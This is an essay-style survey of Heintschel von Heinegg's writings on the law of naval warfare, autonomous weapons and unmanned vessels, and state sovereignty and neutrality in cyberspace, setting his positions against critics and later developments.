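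The best answer to the critics is that showing a rule ought to exist does not prove that it does. This fits the strict view of custom that Heintschel von Heinegg has taken elsewhere. But the answer is weaker than it looks, because few states have the ships to enforce a blockade, so their conduct will naturally provide little evidence of a duty to let food through. The views of states that might suffer a blockade also count towards *opinio iuris*. Nearly every state has also accepted the Fourth Geneva Convention, which requires free passage for some medical supplies and for essential food for young children and expectant mothers, subject to safeguards. Even if the editors are right about custom, a naval commander would still have to consider treaty obligations.

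### Exclusion zones

An exclusion zone is an area of sea that a belligerent tells ships to avoid, usually with a warning that they enter at their own risk. Unlike a blockade, it need not close a particular coast, and the belligerent need not keep a force there to stop every ship. The war zones of the two world wars were early examples. Heintschel von Heinegg wrote about such zones as early as 1990, in a book on a German committee that had worked on the law of naval warfare during the Second World War.

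The second edition of the Newport Manual states that a belligerent may declare a zone but gains no new targets by doing so. The editors apply this to the zone that Russia declared in the Sea of Azov and the northern Black Sea. They accept the zone as a lawful method of warfare, but Russia still may not attack civilian or neutral vessels inside it unless they are military objectives, according to the Lieber Institute. Declaring a zone also does not protect military objectives outside it. In 1982 a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, which was a military objective even though it was outside the zone that Britain had declared around the Falklands.

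Even if a zone does not change who may attack whom, it can keep civilian ships away from the fighting and make mistakes less likely. A commander who detects an unidentified ship inside a well-publicized zone also has somewhat more reason to suspect it, although suspicion alone does not make the ship a target.

A more serious problem is that a zone can stop the enemy's trade almost as a blockade would, without a shot being fired, because insurers raise their prices and shipowners stay away. The belligerent does not have to treat all flags alike or deploy enough ships to make a blockade effective. The editors' rule protects a neutral ship that enters the zone, but it does little for an owner who is afraid to send one.

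### Mines, cables, hospital ships and incidents at sea

His fullest account of the subject for general legal readers is the chapter on armed conflict at sea in Dieter Fleck's handbook of humanitarian law. It began as 18 pages he wrote for the German defence ministry in 1992. He says it had grown to 86 pages by the fourth English edition in 2021.

He has written about sea mines since the early 1990s. The 1907 convention covers only mines that explode on contact, whereas many modern ones react to a ship's sound or magnetic field. In 2014 he wrote about mines that obstruct rights of passage. The conflict over the Strait of Hormuz has made those rights urgent again. Schaller (2026) explains in *Der Konflikt um die Straße von Hormus* that lawyers disagreed even before the Iran war about whether foreign ships have the broad right of transit passage there or, as Iran holds, only innocent passage,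 which would leave the coastal state more control. Iran may not suspend passage or make it depend on permission under either regime.

He paid much less attention to undersea cables at first. The thesis, almost 600 pages long, covers them together with pipelines in a section of about two pages. In 2013 he wrote 28 pages on the status and protection of communications cables for the cyber centre in Tallinn, and he returned to the subject in 2020.

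He wrote commentary for the Red Cross on hospital ships, which neither side may attack or capture. For a ship to be protected, its state must give the other parties its name and description at least ten days before using it. The ship loses this protection if it commits acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian duties and ignores a warning. Some of the treaty's wording is outdated. Article 34, which he covered, bans hospital ships from using secret codes to communicate, although modern satellite links are routinely encrypted.

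In an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, he examined how to tell incidents at sea from hostilities. A coastguard may use reasonable force to stop a foreign fishing boat in peacetime, and excessive force does not by itself start an armed conflict. Fire between the armed forces of two states is different, because he and his co-editors hold in the second edition of the Newport Manual that even minimal armed force by one state against another creates an international armed conflict. They leave open whether the whole law of naval warfare then applies at once. If it does, a state whose frigate has exchanged a few shots with a foreign patrol boat could begin searching neutral merchant ships the same day.

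## His writing on autonomous weapons and cyber operations

Heintschel von Heinegg took a position on unmanned weapons before the worldwide debate about them, which the European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) dates to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. In September 2011 he gave closing remarks at the San Remo round table on new weapons, later printed in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (2012). He complained that the media portrayed drones as autonomous killing machines, and he thought a "gut feeling" had guided some of the discussion at the meeting. In 2015 he published an essay called "The Exasperating Debate on the Legality of Unmanned Systems – Time for a Realistic Approach".

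### Remote control, automation and autonomy

In the 2011 remarks he treats a drone as a platform that may carry weapons, not as a weapon itself, and as a military aircraft if it meets the usual definition. A remote operator is either "in the loop", deciding on each attack, or "on the loop", supervising and able to step in. Automated weapons act on parameters that people set in advance. His example is the modern naval mine, which a passing ship sets off without touching it. He calls such mines common and legally uncontested. He sees the real difficulty in semi-autonomous and autonomous systems, which take over some or all of the finding and choosing of targets.

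Supporters of a ban make much the same distinction. The University of Pretoria's *UP Law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* presents the work of its law professor Christof Heyns. It distinguishes armed drones, where a person still decides to use deadly force, from weapons whose on-board computers decide whom to kill and when.

Machines such as mines have long triggered attacks without a person choosing the victim. This precedent is less useful as an argument against a new treaty, because governments wrote a special convention on contact mines in 1907. Most mines also stay in one place, while an autonomous craft can search for targets.

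### Whether existing law is enough

His argument starts from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones. He also considers the law developed and flexible enough to deal with drones and robots, and he thinks speakers at San Remo were right to reject calls for a new treaty.

Hardly anyone disputes that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. A United Nations group of government experts accepted this in 2019 in a set of 11 guiding principles. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the same group has been divided from the beginning over whether the law is adequate. Docherty (2014) argued against his position on behalf of Human Rights Watch in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. She saw the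 weapons' inability to comply with existing law as a major problem and new law as the best solution.

If she is right about the weapons, existing law already forbids using them, but a treaty could also ban their development and possession before any unlawful attack occurred. At present the main check before a weapon enters service is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which obliges each state to examine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Heintschel von Heinegg conceded in 2011 that pointing to this duty does not settle the legal questions. Others were more sceptical at a conference he organized in Frankfurt (Oder) in February 2015. Singer and Neugebauer (2015), in *Dehumanisierung der Kriegführung*, report serious doubts that such reviews would keep immature weapons out of use, since many states had ignored similar limits before. The discussion ended with the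 view that the effectiveness of the reviews was a matter of faith.

### What the rules demand of a machine

An attacker must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

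Heintschel von Heinegg said in 2011 that distinction is already very demanding with conventional weapons and that the challenges for autonomous systems are obvious. He concludes in a short 2018 chapter, *Unmanned Maritime Systems*, that unmanned naval systems, even autonomous ones, are not unlawful in themselves, but that anyone who uses them must comply with the law on targeting. On this view, a navy may own such systems, but the law limits where and when a commander may use them.

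Critics reply that for some weapons there may be no such place. Docherty (2019) told a later UN meeting that force without meaningful human control would directly challenge humanitarian law. Several speakers in Frankfurt (Oder) doubted that a machine could ever weigh civilian lives against military advantage, partly because computers work in binary code. The argument about binary code now looks weak, since present AI systems can write out such a weighing, but it remains doubtful whether a commander can rely on the result.

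The objection is somewhat weaker at sea. The panel on which he spoke in 2015 found few practical difficulties with distinction and proportionality for unmanned maritime systems, because military targets at sea are isolated. This is plausible for a submarine in mid-ocean, but less so in a crowded strait, where a merchant ship may be a lawful target because it carries troops, which a sensor that identifies ships by their sound cannot detect.

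Some speakers at the conference thought autonomy might even protect civilians, because a machine has no instinct for self-preservation and can take greater risks to check a target before firing. Others replied that a machine also cannot refuse an unlawful order.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack

The 2015 conference report covers responsibility more fully than his San Remo remarks do, though it records the findings of the whole meeting. The participants held that every use of an autonomous weapon involves human action, even if a person only specifies the area and mission or orders the weapon's deployment. Philip Spoerri of the Red Cross had reasoned in the same way at San Remo in 2011, arguing that someone switches the robot on, and that this person and the party to the conflict are responsible for the decision, however much later the attack comes.

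Supporters of a ban see a gap in accountability here, and the conference report partly supports this view. War crimes generally require intent, and an officer who sends out a weapon that then behaves unpredictably may not have intended the result. Singer and Neugebauer call the border between knowingly accepting a risk and mere recklessness especially sensitive. A state can still owe reparation for what its armed forces do, so the gap concerns the punishment of individuals more than the liability of governments. One proposal at the conference was to ban systems that are too unpredictable for anyone to guarantee they will behave lawfully. That ban would be much narrower than the one campaigners want, but the proposal implies that existing law may not be enough for every autonomous weapon.

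Heintschel von Heinegg, Frau and Singer edited the volume that followed, *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018). They use "dehumanization" to mean removing people from navigation, command and decision-making.

### The European Parliament's call for a ban

Many supporters of new rules want to require "meaningful human control" over the decision to attack. The final panel of the 2015 conference rejected the phrase as a legal standard and considered the existing rules sufficient. This fits Heintschel von Heinegg's earlier warning at San Remo that considerations from outside humanitarian law would make that law less persuasive and harder to apply.

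The European Parliament took the other side, calling in February 2014 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots believes this was the Parliament's first resolution on the subject. On 12 September 2018 the Parliament voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for a common European position that ensures meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, according to its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018). In *Heed the European Parliament's Call*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged member states to start negotiating a treaty without delay. In January 2021 a report seeking a European strategy to prohibit such weapons passed by a much smaller majority, 364 to 274, according to Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*.

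In 2023, Heintschel von Heinegg addressed the Parliament's call for a ban in a chapter on lethal autonomous weapons and humanitarian law, which European University Viadrina lists among his publications. Judged by his earlier texts, such a ban is a political choice that existing law does not require. But people who want to change the law can accept his whole account of the present rules and still think that no machine should decide to kill a person. To persuade them, he would have to show that the existing rules work well enough in practice, which depends on armies and engineers as much as on law.

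As of late 2026, no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The UN expert group met again that year, according to a United Nations record. Its 2023 mandate, quoted in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, requires it to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". A single government can therefore block a text, and the result need not be binding.

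### Whether an unmanned vessel can be a warship

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears the outward marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer and has a crew subject to military discipline. A navy can paint the marks on an unmanned boat and put an officer ashore in command of it, but the crew requirement is a problem because nobody is aboard.

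Heintschel von Heinegg argues in the 2018 chapter that little depends on the answer in peacetime. His earlier article *Territorial Sovereignty and Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2013) provides one reason. It derives from several treaties a general principle that objects a state uses only for non-commercial government purposes are immune from interference by other states when they are outside foreign territory. The principle applies whether or not the object has a crew. It was tested on 15 December 2016, when Chinese forces seized an underwater drone that the American survey ship *Bowditch* was operating off the Philippines. Washington called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it about five days later. Schmitt and Goddard recount the incident in a paper for which they thank Heintschel von Heinegg.

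In wartime, the traditional law reserves the stopping and capture of merchant ships to warships and military aircraft. If an unmanned patrol boat that is not a warship orders a neutral freighter to stop, the freighter's captain can argue that the order has no legal force and that ignoring it is not resistance. Heintschel von Heinegg therefore warns that the unsettled status of unmanned craft could prevent navies from using them to stop or capture merchant ships. Using them to attack is easier to justify, because he considers an unmanned craft that carries out attacks a means of warfare, so the rules on weapons and targeting apply to it much as they do to a torpedo.

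One could object that he takes the crew requirement too literally. It is meant to ensure that disciplined people under a responsible officer exercise the state's power, and operators ashore could meet that purpose. In the 2013 article, he himself interprets the law of neutrality by its purpose to apply it to computers. But a captain at sea cannot see who is operating an unmanned boat, and a boarding party still has to inspect the papers and cargo.

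His other 2018 chapter, *Naval Technologies*, in a book edited by William Boothby, also covers unmanned vessels' navigation rights and their position under the law of neutrality. Despite his confidence in existing law, he finds gaps in its protection of cables, pipelines and other seabed installations, and proposes ways to adapt the rules.

### Sovereignty over computer networks

He presented two papers on cyberspace at a 2012 conference in Tallinn, one on sovereignty and one on neutrality, and combined them in the 2013 article. He accepts that no state can own cyberspace as a whole, but it runs on servers, cables and routers, most of which stand on some state's territory and draw on its power grid. He argues that a state may regulate that equipment and that other states must respect its authority there, even if a private company owns the equipment. Some writers had instead called cyberspace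 a "fifth dimension" that belongs to no state and needs rules of its own.

Heintschel von Heinegg sees general agreement that a foreign government's operation violates sovereignty if it physically damages a network. The matter is unsettled if the operation causes little or no damage, and he sets out two views without choosing between them. Those who require damage point to espionage, which international law does not prohibit. Others hold that any intrusion by a state is an exercise of power on foreign territory and therefore unlawful.

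Sovereignty also brings duties. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose from mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Heintschel von Heinegg applies this rule, including its requirement of knowledge, to cyber attacks. He rejects the American military lawyer Matthew Sklerov's argument that a state with weak criminal laws and lax enforcement could be indirectly responsible for attacks by hackers on its territory. Even if an attack comes from a government's own computers, he would presume only that the government should have known about it, and the government could rebut that presumption. Someone else may have taken over the computers, and retaliation against the wrong state could start a larger conflict.

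Not everyone accepts his starting point that sovereignty is a rule a cyber operation can break. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* describes sovereignty's exact role in cyberspace as unresolved, because networks do not fit traditional ideas of geography. Schmitt and Vihul's *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017) answers that the experts behind both Tallinn Manuals accepted the rule unanimously, but he was one of those experts, which makes their agreement weaker support for his view. Governments' own statements are stronger support, and Norway in 2021 and Canada in 2022 both called sovereignty a rule, in positions collected by the Tallinn cyber centre, CCDCOE.

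### Cyber attacks through neutral states

He draws on the Hague conventions of 1907 for the rules on neutrality. Belligerents may not harm networks in neutral territory or launch attacks from them, and a neutral government must stop such misuse if it knows about it and has the means. The conventions are harder to apply when an attack only passes through neutral networks, because malicious code crossing a neutral country's routers resembles both munitions and ordinary communications. Article 2 of the Fifth Hague Convention forbids belligerents to move munitions across neutral territory, while Article 8 says that a neutral state need not stop them from using its telegraph and telephone cables.

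The air-warfare manual that he helped to draft treats military use of a public network such as the internet like a telephone call. Such use does not violate neutrality just because part of the network lies in a neutral state. He finds this reasonable because Article 8 reflects how little control a state has over what passes through its cables, and the same is true of the internet. But he admits that the rule may not be customary law. He found no public evidence from the wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan, Iraq or Georgia that anyone had sent a destructive cyber attack through neutral networks, and a Pentagon report suggested that the United States would treat any malicious activity passing through them as a violation.

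He expects the dispute to matter less than it seems, since most attacks are over before the neutral government learns of them. It would matter more if neutral states had to monitor their networks. The San Remo Manual requires them to watch their waters as far as their means allow, but he doubts that governments would accept the same duty for internet traffic. He would require a neutral state to act in advance only in cases like one where it knows that hackers on its territory are building a cyber weapon for a belligerent. He borrows this idea from naval law, which since 1907 has required neutral governments to prevent warships from being fitted out in their ports.

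If a neutral state cannot or will not stop a serious violation, the injured belligerent may act itself, normally after giving notice and a reasonable time to respond. A cyber attack may leave no time for these steps, and the law allows an immediate response only when the threat is serious and immediate and there is no feasible alternative. Heintschel von Heinegg thinks it highly probable that belligerents with vital interests at stake will take measures against neutral networks, including physical force. The law of neutrality exists to keep wars from spreading, and he warns that enforcing it this way could spread them.
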